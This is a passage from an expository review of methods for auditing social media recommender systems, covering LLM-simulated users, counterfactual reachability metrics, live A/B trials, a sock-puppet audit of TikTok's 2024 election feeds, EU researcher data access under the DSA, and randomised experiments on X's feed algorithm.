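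Bougie, Marconi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Offline A/B Testing*, gave their simulated users daily schedules, with times, places and moods. The simulator predicted a shopper's exact next action 35% of the time, compared with 24% for the best earlier simulator. It also matched the results of 55 past experiments on a food recommender more closely than other simulators did. When the researchers used it to choose settings for a real service, the average number of items users liked rose from 5.44 to 6.12. These results are good evidence that the simulator can predict engagement, but they don't show whether it can predict distress. The researchers regard simulated users as a complement to real feedback, especially for groups that language models represent poorly. They also expect that continuous media feeds may need simulated users whose preferences change over time. A teenager who gradually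 becomes absorbed in dieting videos is an example of such a user.

Two studies from Amazon tested whether simulated users could predict the results of A/B tests, in which a company randomly gives people one of two versions and compares the results. In *Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation*, Benomar, Łajewska and colleagues (2026) correctly predicted the direction of the effect in 75% of 20 tests on clicks and 80% of 20 on subscriptions when the simulated users rated two designs side by side. When the simulated users saw the designs separately, accuracy was 40% to 45%, worse than tossing a coin. The researchers excluded tests with unclear results.

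*Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?* (Hut and Masoero, 2026) gives reasons to be cautious about such percentages. Hut and Masoero's simulator got the direction right in 70% of 67 marketing tests, but always guessing "positive" would have been right in 57%. They also estimated that rerunning a real test would give the same direction as the original only 69% of the time, which makes it hard to tell a good simulator from a mediocre one on this benchmark. The simulated effects were usually far too large. Adjusting the simulator to match users' behaviour before each test reduced the squared error about 77-fold in the 16 tests where they tried it. Both studies dealt with marketing and page designs, which are simpler than a feed that responds to each user.

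In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026) simulated changes to a feed to find out how to interest people in reliable news. They gave 13,835 simulated users feeds of 40 real posts from X, 20 times each. Adding two news posts at random positions raised news from 1.1% to 7.6% of users' actions, and putting those two posts in first and third place raised it to 40.8%. The effect of adding news agreed well with an experiment on people, but the researchers did not check the much larger effect of position in this way. There is reason to doubt its size, because each simulated user received all 40 posts at once, whereas a person scrolls down from the top, and language models are known to favour options because of their position in a list. Benomar and colleagues shuffled their designs because of this bias.

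Developers should pause a release if the recommender shows a plausible simulated teenager too many dieting videos, at least until someone has investigated. If simulated teenagers seem content with the feed, that is weak evidence that real teenagers would be.

### If the user had acted differently

Auditors can also rerun the recommender for the same user with a different history, which helps to separate its influence from the user's own choices. Akpinar, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Metrics for Auditing Black-Box Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns*, give the example of someone on Instagram who watches only dog videos even when the app suggests others. Her feed is narrow because of her own taste, but counting its topics can't distinguish her from someone whose feed the recommender has narrowed.

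Their method has three steps. The auditor decides which changes to a user's history or to the training data to allow, chooses an outcome, usually the next recommendation, and defines a number that summarises how the outcome responds. They describe two such numbers:

reachability of item k = the highest probability of recommending k that the user could achieve by changing at most B of her ratings

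instability = the largest change in her recommendations that could result from changing the data of at most B other users

Akpinar and colleagues call the second measure stability, although a higher value means less stability. Reachability measures how much control a user has over her feed, and instability measures how much others have over it. If a job seeker changes industry, edits her profile and searches for new jobs, but suitable openings still don't appear, those openings are unreachable and she lacks agency. If a small group can change a stranger's recommendations by repeatedly watching certain videos, the stranger also lacks agency. An auditor can measure both without seeing inside the model, but may need to retrain it on altered data, which outsiders can rarely do with a live platform.

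Sharma, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns*, extended these measures over time. In past-k reachability, the auditor keeps the last k items the user received, changes the user's ratings of them, and recalculates today's recommendations. In future-k reachability, the user rates each new item for k steps, and the recommender responds to each rating. Past and future instability are defined in the same way, except that another user's ratings are changed.

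Suppose the toy feed now shows a girl cooking videos 40% of the time and dieting videos the rest. If different ratings of her last five videos could have raised cooking to 90%, past-5 reachability is 0.9, and her own behaviour explains much of the feed. If she can raise cooking to at most 45% over the next five videos, future-5 reachability is 0.45, and she has little power to change the feed now. TikTok users may have a similar lack of control, since the European Commission has preliminarily found that the app's "not interested" button stops working after a while.

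Sharma and colleagues tested their measures on a million ratings of 3,706 films. Users could influence their own recommendations more over five steps than over one, but they could also influence each other's more. Instability was mostly close to either 0 or 1, so another user's ratings tended to change someone's recommendations either hardly at all or almost completely. They also compared matrix factorisation, which gives each user and film a list of numbers and predicts ratings from how well the lists match, with a recurrent network, which processes a user's history in order. Matrix factorisation gave users more reachability but less stability.

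The paper concludes that more randomness gives users more reachability, but its own measurements show the opposite. In its recommenders, an item's probability is proportional to e^(β × score), so a higher β makes choices less random. With β = 5, changing past ratings raised some films' probabilities about a thousandfold, while with β = 0.8 the gain was tenfold at best and usually tiny. The measurements are more believable than the conclusion because they fit the formula. Before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1, raising a film's score by 1 multiplies its value by about 148 with β = 5 but only by about 2.2 with β = 0.8. However, a film that starts with a one in a million chance of being recommended would still have only a one in a thousand chance after a thousandfold gain.

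When an auditor cannot access the model's internals, a low reachability figure may also mean that the search missed the best set of ratings. In the film experiments, searches without this access found smaller gains than searches with it.

Low reachability shows a lack of agency more reliably than high reachability shows agency, because the definition takes the best possible set of ratings and nobody tells users which ratings those are. Akpinar and colleagues suggest averaging over random changes instead, which would be closer to what people can manage without help. Sharma and colleagues argue that a narrow feed doesn't violate a user's agency if she could have avoided it by rating past videos differently. That is reasonable for cat videos, but being able to escape by disliking the right five videos is a poor safeguard for a girl who is developing an eating disorder. A feed that gives her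 this control can still exceed the limit of two in 50.

### A limited live trial

In a live trial, or A/B test, the company randomly gives a small group of users, perhaps 1%, the new recommender and compares them with similar users who keep the current feed. Because the assignment is random, a difference between the groups larger than chance would produce must come from the new recommender. Howard and colleagues regard this ability to show causes as the main advantage of experiments. One measure they describe is the violative view rate, the percentage of views that go to content that breaks the platform's rules. This rate leaves out permitted dieting videos, so for the toy feed the company would also have to label those. Such trials require large stores of data and skilled staff, so Howard and colleagues expect that the smallest services will often have to rely on simpler methods.

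A trial can be small if the harm is common. With about 500 showings in each group, an increase from 2.9% to 10.5% in harm reports would be hard to mistake for chance. But if the new feed pushed one teenager in 10,000 into a serious eating disorder, a trial with 1,000 teenagers would have about a 90% chance of containing no such case. Auditors would learn almost nothing about the most serious risk from a clean result. A trial with 1% of users also gives video makers little reason to change what they produce, so it misses some of the feedback that replay also misses. Independent researchers can run longer field experiments after release.

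### Facebook's emotional-contagion experiment

The best-known dispute over live trials concerns an experiment on the News Feeds of 689,003 Facebook users from 11 to 18 January 2012. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014), in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, presented it as one of the tests that Facebook regularly ran on its ranking algorithm. Facebook left out some posts with positive words for one group of users and some posts with negative words for another. Each such post had between a 10% and a 90% chance of being left out whenever the user loaded the feed. For control groups, Facebook left out a similar proportion of posts at random.

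People who saw fewer positive posts then used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts, and slightly more negative ones. Those who saw fewer negative posts did the reverse. The researchers concluded that emotions spread through the network, although they had measured people's words, not their feelings.

Most of the outcry over Facebook's emotional contagion study concerned consent and oversight, according to *Emotional Contagion* in Matthew Salganik's textbook *Bit by Bit*. Users had agreed only to Facebook's general data policy, which the researchers called informed consent. Cornell University, where two of them worked, decided that its ethics board didn't need to review the study because Facebook had run it for internal purposes. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, the journal's editor, Verma (2014), accepted that a private company had no duty to follow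 the US rules on human research, but was still concerned that Facebook might not have fully respected the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting participants opt out.

The philosopher Alex John London and four co-authors defended the study in a journal comment written on behalf of 27 other ethicists. Carnegie Mellon University's *Facebook Study Did Not Breach Research Ethics* (2014) quotes him as saying that Facebook should have sought an ethics review but didn't need explicit consent, because users could reasonably expect it to alter their rankings. HIIG's *All the world's a laboratory* summarises the psychologist Tal Yarkoni's argument that the effect was too small to call manipulation and that platforms constantly nudge users in similar ways.

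The small size of the effect is a weak defence of the experiment, because nobody knew it would be small until the experiment was over, and a tiny average can hide a large effect on a few people. The paper describes choosing participants at random from people who used Facebook in English, and mentions no exclusion for age or mental health.

In *Please, Corporations, Experiment on Us*, Meyer and Chabris argue that companies constantly change their products for everyone without asking, and that the special outrage at experiments comes from a "moral illusion". Marginal Revolution's *Why Do Experiments Make People Uneasy?* (2019) describes 16 studies by Meyer and colleagues in which people objected to comparing two policies but not to imposing either one on everybody. If Facebook may give a new ranking to all its users, it is usually safer to give it to a few first and check for harm.

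This argument works when a company has no good reason to think that either version is harmful. It doesn't justify a trial designed to make people sadder, or one that gives some users a feed that earlier tests have shown to be risky. In the toy feed, replay suggests that raising w to 4 would more than triple harm reports, so the company shouldn't try it on teenagers. It could ask adults to volunteer, with an outside review and a fixed limit at which the trial stops, but their reactions would be a poor guide to those of a 15-year-old who has started to eat less. If the company can't safely test the change on the people it is most likely to hurt, it should leave their feeds as they are.

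## Auditing what a deployed recommender shows

Once a recommender is deployed, auditors can record what it shows rather than only estimate it, but every user gets a different feed and only the platform has all of them. Outside auditors have to rely on accounts they run themselves, publicly visible content, data that users share, or records that the platform provides.

### Where the evidence comes from

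| Source | What it can reveal | Where it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Sock-puppet accounts | How the feed responds to something the auditor controls, such as what an account has watched | The accounts don't behave like people |
| Automated collection of public pages | Which items exist, who posted them and how many likes they have | Public counts don't show whose feeds an item reached |
| Data donated by users | What real people received, sometimes over years | Volunteers differ from other users, and their own choices helped to shape their feeds |
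| Data supplied by the platform | What all users received, and the results of internal experiments | The company chooses what to include and can stop supplying it |

Suppose an auditor wants to know how many extreme-dieting videos the toy feed sends to 15-year-olds. She can use sock-puppet accounts registered as 15-year-olds to test whether watching three dieting videos brings more of them, but not to learn how many real teenagers watch three. She can also scrape public pages (collect them automatically) to count the platform's dieting videos and their views, but a video with a million views may have reached hardly any minors.

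An auditor could also ask teenagers to donate their viewing histories. These would show real feeds, but a girl who is hiding an eating disorder may be especially unlikely to volunteer. The company's own logs would provide the most direct evidence because they cover every user, though an analysis of teenagers' accounts would miss those the system classifies as adults.

Access to company data can also end suddenly. Twitter withdrew its free research access in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for tracking public posts, a year later (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). According to Bruns's notes on her keynote (2026, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*), Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS argued for combining sources and warned that most of what researchers know about platforms concerns their most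 active and visible users.

### How a sock-puppet audit works

Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues used sock-puppet accounts to test whether TikTok treated supporters of the two main American parties alike (*Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, *Nature*, 2026). They chose TikTok because its "For You" feed gives users little control over the next video, so differences between feeds are less likely to come from what people search for.

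**Creating the accounts.** Each week from 30 April to 4 November 2024, the team set up 21 new accounts, each on its own Android phone. They made up names from common American ones and gave every user an age between 22 and 24. They faked the phones' locations to place them in New York (a Democratic state), Texas (a Republican state) or Georgia (a swing state). In each state, the team planned to make three accounts Democratic and three Republican. Another three, all in Georgia, stayed neutral. At the end of each week, the team wiped the phones.

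To train the partisan accounts, the researchers compiled a list of 54 partisan channels and paired Democratic channels with Republican ones that had similar numbers of followers and likes. Each partisan account then watched up to 50 recent videos from each of eight channels on its side, for one minute per video. The neutral accounts skipped this stage.

After a day's pause, the partisan accounts spent six days on the "For You" feed. Every account watched ten videos an hour, for up to ten seconds each, regardless of topic. The pauses were meant to keep TikTok from detecting that the accounts were automated. The audit recorded more than 280,000 recommendations.

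**Labelling.** The researchers analysed only the 22.8% of distinct videos that had an English transcript. Three language models judged whether each transcript was political and, if so, whether it was for or against either party, or neutral, and the majority verdict became the label. As a check, three political science students labelled 500 transcripts. They also watched samples of videos without transcripts. A smaller share of these was political, but the political ones were divided between the parties in much the same way.

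In *Auditing TikTok’s Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives*, the researchers matched Democratic and Republican accounts from the same state and week, and cut the longer record in each pair to the length of the shorter. They dropped pairs with fewer than 150 videos each. Their preregistered minimum was 500, but many accounts did not reach it. Of 567 runs, 323 remained. The researchers also report losing weeks of data when the Texas phones went offline and nobody was there to fix them.

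Two groups of accounts will always differ a little by chance. To judge whether a gap was too large to be explained by chance, the researchers divided it by its standard error, which is roughly the size of a typical chance fluctuation. A result above about 2 usually counts as significant. For videos that favoured an account's own side, they got 5.83 in New York, 5.83 in Georgia and 9.21 in Texas.

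The number of accounts matters more for this test than the number of videos. Hundreds of videos on one phone all follow from the same training, so they are not independent evidence. An auditor who treated 280,000 recommendations as independent would find almost any gap statistically significant. Ibrahim and colleagues allowed for this in their regression models by grouping the errors by account and week.

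### What the 11.5% and 7.5% measure

The study counts a video as Republican-aligned if it praises Republicans or attacks Democrats, and as Democratic-aligned if it does the reverse. The two main results compare how often the accounts received each kind.

| Published figure | What the researchers compared | Which accounts received more |
|---|---|---|
| 11.5% | Videos aligned with the account's own party | Republican |
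| 7.5% | Videos aligned with the other party | Democratic |

So if 60% of the political videos sent to Republican accounts had favoured Republicans, about 48.5% of those sent to Democratic accounts would have favoured Democrats. The 60% is invented, but it shows how to read the result. It does not mean that TikTok showed everyone 11.5% more Republican videos. (In one passage of the article the figure is 11.8%.)

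This reading treats the figures as percentage points, which isn't explicit in the article but is supported by its other numbers. Democratic accounts received anti-Democratic videos 14.2% of the time and pro-Republican videos 2.9% of the time, for a total of 17.1%. Republican accounts received anti-Republican videos 5.8% of the time and pro-Democratic videos 2.3% of the time, for a total of 8.1%. Democratic accounts got more than twice as much material from the other side, so the 7.5% can't be a relative increase. The gap of 9 percentage points is fairly close to 7.5, and different ways of averaging may explain the remaining difference.

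The same numbers show that the second asymmetry came from attacks. Democratic and Republican accounts were about equally likely to see praise for the other party, but Democratic accounts saw many more attacks on their own side, especially in videos about immigration, crime and foreign policy. Abortion was the main subject on which Republican accounts saw the other side's videos.

### Whether popularity explains the gap

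Republican videos might have been more popular. To test this, the researchers built 48 models of a feed driven by public engagement figures. The study's preprint, *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2025), describes 16 measures, such as likes, comments, followers and combinations of these. Each measure had three versions, one that ignored a video's age and two that favoured newer videos. The methods section of the *Nature* article gives the number of models as 39, without explaining the difference.

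For a given week, each model randomly draws as many videos as an account watched from those the accounts had seen by then. It weights the draw by a measure such as likes, so a video with twice as many likes is about twice as likely to be drawn. The researchers then subtracted the share of Democratic-aligned videos from the share of Republican-aligned ones, and repeated the draw 100 times.

On this scale the real recommendations had a Republican skew of about 0.2. Every model produced a much smaller skew, and many leaned Democratic. The researchers also calculated that an unknown popularity measure could explain the whole skew only if Republican videos' lead on it were 9.4 times their lead on the most favourable combination of publicly available numbers.

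This is good evidence against the simple explanation that TikTok promotes whatever gets the most likes, comments or shares. It is weaker evidence against the broader explanation that TikTok ranks videos by engagement. The public figures don't include watch time, as the researchers acknowledge, and they are totals for all users, whereas a recommender predicts what each user will do. TikTok could have ranked videos purely by predicted viewing time and still produced this result, if it predicted longer viewing for anti-Democratic videos.

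The lottery also amplifies small differences in score less than ranking does. Recommenders usually sort items by score, so an item with a slightly higher score can be chosen every time instead of slightly more often. A small Republican lead in some hidden measure might therefore produce a large skew. The figure of 9.4 appears to depend on the lottery, and probably overstates the lead required.

Yasir Zaki, one of the researchers, told Dolan (2026), in *TikTok disproportionately served anti-Democratic videos during the 2024 election, study finds*, that differences in how people engage with the content can't explain the pattern. This goes further than the research article, which makes the claim only about engagement that outsiders can observe.

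### Four baselines, four verdicts

Any claim that a feed is skewed depends on what the auditor thinks it should have contained. Suppose the toy feed starts to carry political videos and shows one user 100 of them, 60 leaning Republican and 40 leaning Democratic. It selected these from 1,000 available political videos, 700 Republican and 300 Democratic. The model estimates that this user has a 4.5% chance of liking each Republican video and a 7% chance of liking each Democratic one.

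| Baseline | Republican videos expected in 100 | Verdict on a feed with 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50 | 10 too many |
| Shares of available videos | 70 | 10 too few |
| Chronological feed | 45 | 15 too many |
| Predicted engagement | 60 | No skew |

The chronological figure assumes that 45 of the newest 100 political posts by accounts she follows lean Republican. For predicted engagement, the expected likes are 700 × 0.045 = 31.5 for Republican videos and 300 × 0.07 = 21 for Democratic ones, so Republican videos account for 60% of the expected likes.

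Even "predicted engagement" is ambiguous. The 60 comes from a lottery like the one in the TikTok study. If the feed instead showed the 100 videos with the highest predicted chance of a like, all of them would be Democratic, so 60 Republican videos would be a large skew.

Each of these baselines suits a different audit criterion. Equal shares suit the criterion that both parties should get the same exposure during a campaign, a rule an auditor might borrow from broadcasting. Shares of available videos suit the criterion that each video deserves the same chance, but this baseline favors whoever uploads the most, including anyone who floods the platform with near-copies. A chronological feed shows what ranking adds to the user's own choice of accounts, but it gives extra space to people who post often and can't be used for an account that follows nobody.

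Using predicted engagement as the baseline tests whether the company did anything beyond pursuing its usual objective. A company would probably prefer this baseline, but it is the wrong one if people are worried about the objective itself. A feed that sends a girl dieting videos because she watches them passes this test. As with thresholds, auditors should choose the baseline before they collect any data.

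Ibrahim and colleagues state in their 2025 preprint that their main comparison assumes equal proportions of Republican-aligned and Democratic-aligned videos. If creators had made twice as many anti-Democratic videos as anti-Republican ones, even a recommender that didn't factor in politics could have sent the two groups different feeds. The 48 models don't show whether this happened, because they draw from videos that TikTok had already recommended, not from all videos on the platform.

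Among the 50 most-followed channels that the preprint's team identified on each side, the Democratic ones had published more videos but had fewer followers than the Republican ones. This makes it less likely that there were simply more Republican videos, but large channels are only part of the supply.

Neutral accounts could have provided another baseline. If they received few attacks on either party, for example, an auditor could tell whether training had increased the attacks shown to one group or reduced those shown to the other. The team had neutral accounts only in Georgia because running more phones at once made TikTok more likely to detect them.

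### From a difference to its cause

Random chance is not a plausible explanation of the TikTok result, but any of several other causes could have produced the same recommendations. Creators may have supplied more anti-Democratic videos on certain subjects. Users may have watched such videos for longer, in which case the recommender learned to promote them without anyone intending it. Someone at TikTok may have adjusted a filter or a ranking weight.

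The training may also have differed in ways unrelated to party. Eight of the 12 Democratic training channels belonged to officeholders, while the Republican ones more often belonged to independent creators. TikTok's algorithm could have responded to an apparent preference for fiery commentators in one group and members of Congress in the other, and sent them different feeds. The Republican training videos also contained somewhat more attacks on the other party, although the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers found that attacks in the training videos did not predict which accounts later received attacks, but they accept that the difference may have contributed.

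To test the point about commentators, an auditor could run a second experiment, training one set of Democratic and Republican accounts only on independent creators and another only on officeholders. She could then check whether the gap is the same in both sets. To distinguish between the remaining explanations, she would need internal evidence, such as the videos that reached the ranker, their predicted viewing times and the history of the settings.

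None of this evidence indicates whether TikTok intended to help Republicans. Zaki told Dolan that the study documents "a pattern in outcomes, not intent". The recommendations may be enough for an audit if the legal or moral standard forbids unequal exposure whatever the reason, but auditors also need documents and witnesses if it forbids only deliberate favouritism.

### What artificial accounts leave out

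The audit establishes how TikTok treated these accounts, but TikTok could fairly object that no one uses the app as they did. The researchers had the accounts watch every video for ten seconds, so they never skipped a boring one after one second or watched a good one twice. This made the two groups comparable, but it removed the behaviour to which a recommender normally responds. A person whose feed filled up with attacks on her own party might scroll past them, and the recommender might then stop sending them. She might instead watch them angrily to the end and get more.

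The accounts were also new, lasted a week and posed as people in their early twenties. The result may not hold for a 50-year-old with four years of viewing history, for Spanish-language videos or for other states. The researchers list all these limits. They could not study the weeks after the election because TikTok increased its detection of automated accounts after 11 November. A platform might also treat accounts differently if it recognises them as tests.

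To see whether real users noticed anything similar, the team surveyed 1,008 Americans who use TikTok. Republicans were more likely to report an increase in content favourable to their party than Democrats were for theirs. This agrees with the audit but adds little to it. The survey asked people to remember how their feeds had changed since March 2024. The Republicans won an election in that period, which alone may have made Republicans think their feeds had become more favourable. About 55% of the respondents were Republicans and 82% had a degree, so they weren't typical users.

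Other designs give up some of the control. In *Exposure to news and political content on TikTok*, Ge, Gautam and colleagues (2026) ran about 200 sock-puppet accounts during the same election and varied the accounts' interest in news and politics to see how much of each they would be shown. Measuring this requires no assumption about how many videos each party should get. The better remedy for the objection about artificial behaviour is to combine sock puppets with donated data, which Ibrahim and colleagues hope to do next. If volunteers' feeds show the same gap, that objection becomes much weaker. Finding out whether the gap changes anyone's opinions would need a separate study of effects.

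### Researchers' access under the Digital Services Act

Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers two ways to get data from very large platforms and search engines.

| | Public data, Article 40(12) | Non-public data, Article 40(4) |
|---|---|---|
| In effect since | 2023 | October 2025 |
| Who decides | The platform | The regulator of the country where the platform is established |
| Must the researcher belong to a research organisation? | No | Yes |
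| Possible use for the toy feed | Collect public videos that promote extreme dieting | Count such videos in the feeds of users under 18 |

To get either public or non-public data, researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and ask only for what they need. They must also be studying systemic risks in the EU, such as those to elections or minors. According to *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, a guide from the Irish media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, those who receive non-public data must also publish their results free of charge, and researchers should first check whether public data would be enough.

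Most of the large platforms have their European headquarters in Ireland, so most requests for non-public data end up with the Irish regulator. A researcher applies through an EU portal, either directly to the Irish regulator or to the regulator in her own country, which makes a first assessment and forwards the application to Ireland. If the Irish regulator approves her, it sends the platform a "reasoned request" for the data. According to Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, a law firm's guide, the platform may then ask for changes to the request, the two sides may go to mediation, and the regulator can withdraw access later if the researcher breaks the conditions.

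A researcher also has to work out which data to request. Platforms must publish catalogues of their data, but Weller described the catalogues so far as superficial. Under the detailed rules on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the catalogues need not be complete, and researchers may request data that isn't listed. The most valuable data for an auditor would probably be the results of the platform's own A/B tests, which researchers requested while the EU was preparing the rules. An auditor could use them to see how a change to the ranking affected people's feeds, which sock-puppet accounts can rarely show.

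Access to non-public data has been slow. National regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). When Weller spoke in mid-September, they had not approved any. The DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* describes one team's application for TikTok data, made on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened. The Irish regulator rejected it on 19 February 2026, although two members of the team had taken part in a pilot project on this kind of access. Ibrahim and colleagues' whole audit took 27 weeks. A team that wanted internal data on an election would have to apply long before the campaign began, and couldn't count on an answer in time.

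So in 2026 the legal right to non-public data gave outsiders little actual access, and they still depended on public data, data donated by users and sock-puppet accounts. Official auditors don't have to rely on that right, because the DSA gives them separate powers.

### The fine on X

On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, the first penalty for breaking the DSA. The three grounds were researchers' access to data, X's repository of advertisements, and its blue checkmarks, which the Commission considered deceptive. The fine did not concern what X's recommender shows.

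*What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) analyses the partly redacted decision that a committee of the US House of Representatives published. It puts the share of the fine for restricting researchers at €40 million and gives this as 30% of the total, though it is actually a third. This part of the case concerned only public data, and X sold equivalent access to anyone for $5,000 a month or more.

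For five months after the obligation took effect, X had no defined process for assessing applications and approved none. In May 2024 it accepted 4.7% of applications. Three employees handled the requests part-time. X often asked applicants for more information on one point, then rejected their applications on another. It also turned down researchers outside the EU, and its terms of service prohibited scraping. The Commission found breaches on eligibility, the handling of applications, limits on the amount of data and the ban on scraping, but not on how long access lasted.

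The Commission's reasoning matters to auditors of other platforms. The Commission held that researchers who request public data don't have to be affiliated with an institution or based in the EU, and that charging them can unlawfully restrict their work. It also held that a platform can't use its terms of service to stop eligible researchers from scraping public data, and that these researchers don't need to ask permission first. A platform may still block a scraper it detects, and the researcher then has to show that she qualifies. It is less clear whether this protection covers the personalised feed of a sock-puppet account, which isn't public in the way a post is.

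X had until mid-April 2026 to draw up an action plan that would make access free and faster and lift the ban on scraping. X and Elon Musk have asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision. On 24 September 2026 the US government applied to intervene on their side, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026). Cook and Chan's *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (2026) reports that the Commission replied the next day that it was ready to defend the fine in court. If the court annuls the findings on access, researchers will lose the clearest official statement so far that they may collect public data without a platform's consent.

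## Measuring how a recommender changes people's views and behaviour

Dieting videos do not necessarily harm a girl who sees them, and nobody can observe how she would have eaten with a different feed. Studies of a recommender's effects therefore compare groups of people who had different feeds.

To measure a feed's effect by comparing groups of users, the groups need to be alike in everything except the feed, and groups that people choose for themselves rarely are. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, surveyed American users of X in 2023. Those who used the chronological feed were slightly older than those who used the algorithmic one, more likely to have a college education (63% against 56%) and more likely to read X for serious news. Any difference in the two groups' political views might therefore have had nothing to do with the feed.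 Random assignment, which companies use in their own A/B tests, solves this problem because chance decides who gets which feed.

### The intention-to-treat effect

People don't always stick to the feed that researchers assign them. The usual solution is to ignore this and compare everyone by assignment:

intention-to-treat effect = average outcome of everyone assigned to feed A − average outcome of everyone assigned to feed B

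Suppose researchers randomly assign half of a group of teenagers to stay on the toy feed and the other half to switch to a chronological one. Those assigned to the toy feed then skip an average of 2.0 meals a week, and those assigned to the chronological feed skip 1.7. The intention-to-treat effect of the toy feed is 0.3 meals a week, even if a fifth of the chronological group secretly switched back.

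Leaving out the teenagers who switched back would ruin the comparison. If they skip an average of 3.5 meals a week, the rest of the chronological group must average 1.25, and the gap with the toy feed grows from 0.3 to 0.75 when they are left out. Much of this increase is false, because the toy-feed group's average still includes teenagers who would have switched back. A sounder estimate for teenagers who use whichever feed they are given is 0.3 divided by 0.8, the share whose feed really changed, or about 0.38 meals a week.

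### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier and colleagues ran their experiment without X's cooperation by paying users to stay on one of two tabs. In 2023 users could choose between a "For you" tab, which X's algorithm filled, and a "Following" tab, which showed posts from accounts they followed, newest first.

The polling company YouGov recruited active users in July 2023, and 6,043 of them completed a first survey. The researchers assigned each person to the algorithmic or the chronological feed with equal probability. After seven weeks, 4,965 people answered a second survey. Before the experiment, 76% had used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one, so there were two experiments. One measured the effect of switching the algorithm on for the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed, and the other measured the effect of switching it off for the remaining 3,759.

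The table gives intention-to-treat effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. An effect of 0.12 would move someone from the middle of the sample to about the 55th percentile.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on (95% confidence interval) | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | 0.14 (0.03 to 0.25) | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | 0.11 (0.02 to 0.20) | 0.04 |
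| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | 0.08 (0.01 to 0.16) | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | 0.12 (0.03 to 0.21) | 0.01 |
| All the political attitudes above, combined | 0.12 (0.04 to 0.21) | 0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |

None of the effects of switching off was statistically significant.

On individual questions, people for whom the researchers switched on the algorithm were 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 13.0), and 5.5 points more likely to call the Trump investigations unacceptable (0.8 to 10.2). These intervals are wide, so the effects could be close to zero or about twice the published figures.

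Neither switch changed people's party loyalties or their affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly they feel towards their own party than towards the other one. For switching on, the published p-value implies a margin of error of roughly 0.04 standard deviations either way, so the trial wasn't simply too small to detect an effect. There was also no significant effect on well-being.

In the second survey, 85.38% of participants said they used their assigned feed always or most of the time. Among participants who ran a browser extension that recorded their settings, 89.15% were on the assigned feed. If 15% of each group had used the wrong feed throughout, the effect on people who complied would be about 1.4 times the intention-to-treat effect, or 0.17 instead of 0.12 for the combined attitudes.

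Dropouts could have distorted the results if one feed had driven away a particular kind of person. Attrition was reassuringly similar in the two groups, at 21.88% for the chronological feed and 21.72% for the algorithmic feed. These rates must count some people who never finished the first survey, since the loss from 6,043 to 4,965 is only 18%. People who had to change feeds dropped out slightly more often than those who didn't. Gauthier and colleagues calculated how much selective dropout could have changed the results and concluded that it didn't explain them.

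The effect seems to come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. The sample was too small to test such differences reliably, and only 21% of it was Republican.

### Why switching off did not undo switching on

The results support an asymmetry between switching the algorithm on and switching it off. If switching it off had undone the effect of switching it on, the combined attitudes would have moved by about −0.12. The published p-value implies an interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06 for switching off, which rules that out. The fact that only one of the two effects was significant would not be enough on its own to show an asymmetry.

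The researchers' explanation is that people follow accounts the algorithm shows them and keep following them afterwards. Compared with the chronological feed, X's algorithm made conservative posts about 20% more likely to appear, posts from political activists 27% more likely, and posts from news organisations 58% less likely. Switching the algorithm on made people more likely to follow conservative activists, by 0.18 standard deviations (0.05 to 0.32). Switching it off didn't significantly change the kinds of accounts people followed.

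To see whether these new follows mattered, the researchers compared what participants would see in the chronological tab. X's ranking has no influence there, so any difference must come from which accounts people follow and how often those accounts post. Seven weeks with the algorithm on had raised the share of posts from conservative accounts in that tab by 9.0 percentage points (2.6 to 15.5), an increase of 60%. Part of the algorithm's influence would therefore remain after someone went back to the chronological feed.

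This evidence is persuasive about the feeds but less so about people's opinions, because Gauthier and colleagues never switched the algorithm on and then off for the same people. They compared the effect of switching it on for people who had preferred a chronological feed with the effect of switching it off for people who mostly had the default. They chose at random who switched within each group, but people's existing feed setting determined which group they were in. Reweighting the groups to match in age, education and similar traits left the results much the same, but the researchers accept that the groups may differ in ways they didn't measure, such as a desire for control. A direct test would switch the algorithm on for some people, switch it off again, and survey them months later.

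An auditor who tests a recommender only by switching it off could miss effects it has already had. Such effects may also weaken remedies like the DSA's requirement that very large platforms offer at least one feed that isn't based on profiling. A user who chooses that feed after years on the algorithmic one may still follow the accounts that the algorithm recommended.

### The 2020 Facebook and Instagram experiment

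The best-known earlier trial, reported in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (2023), tested only the effect of switching the algorithm off. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues worked with Meta to move a random sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months around the 2020 American election.

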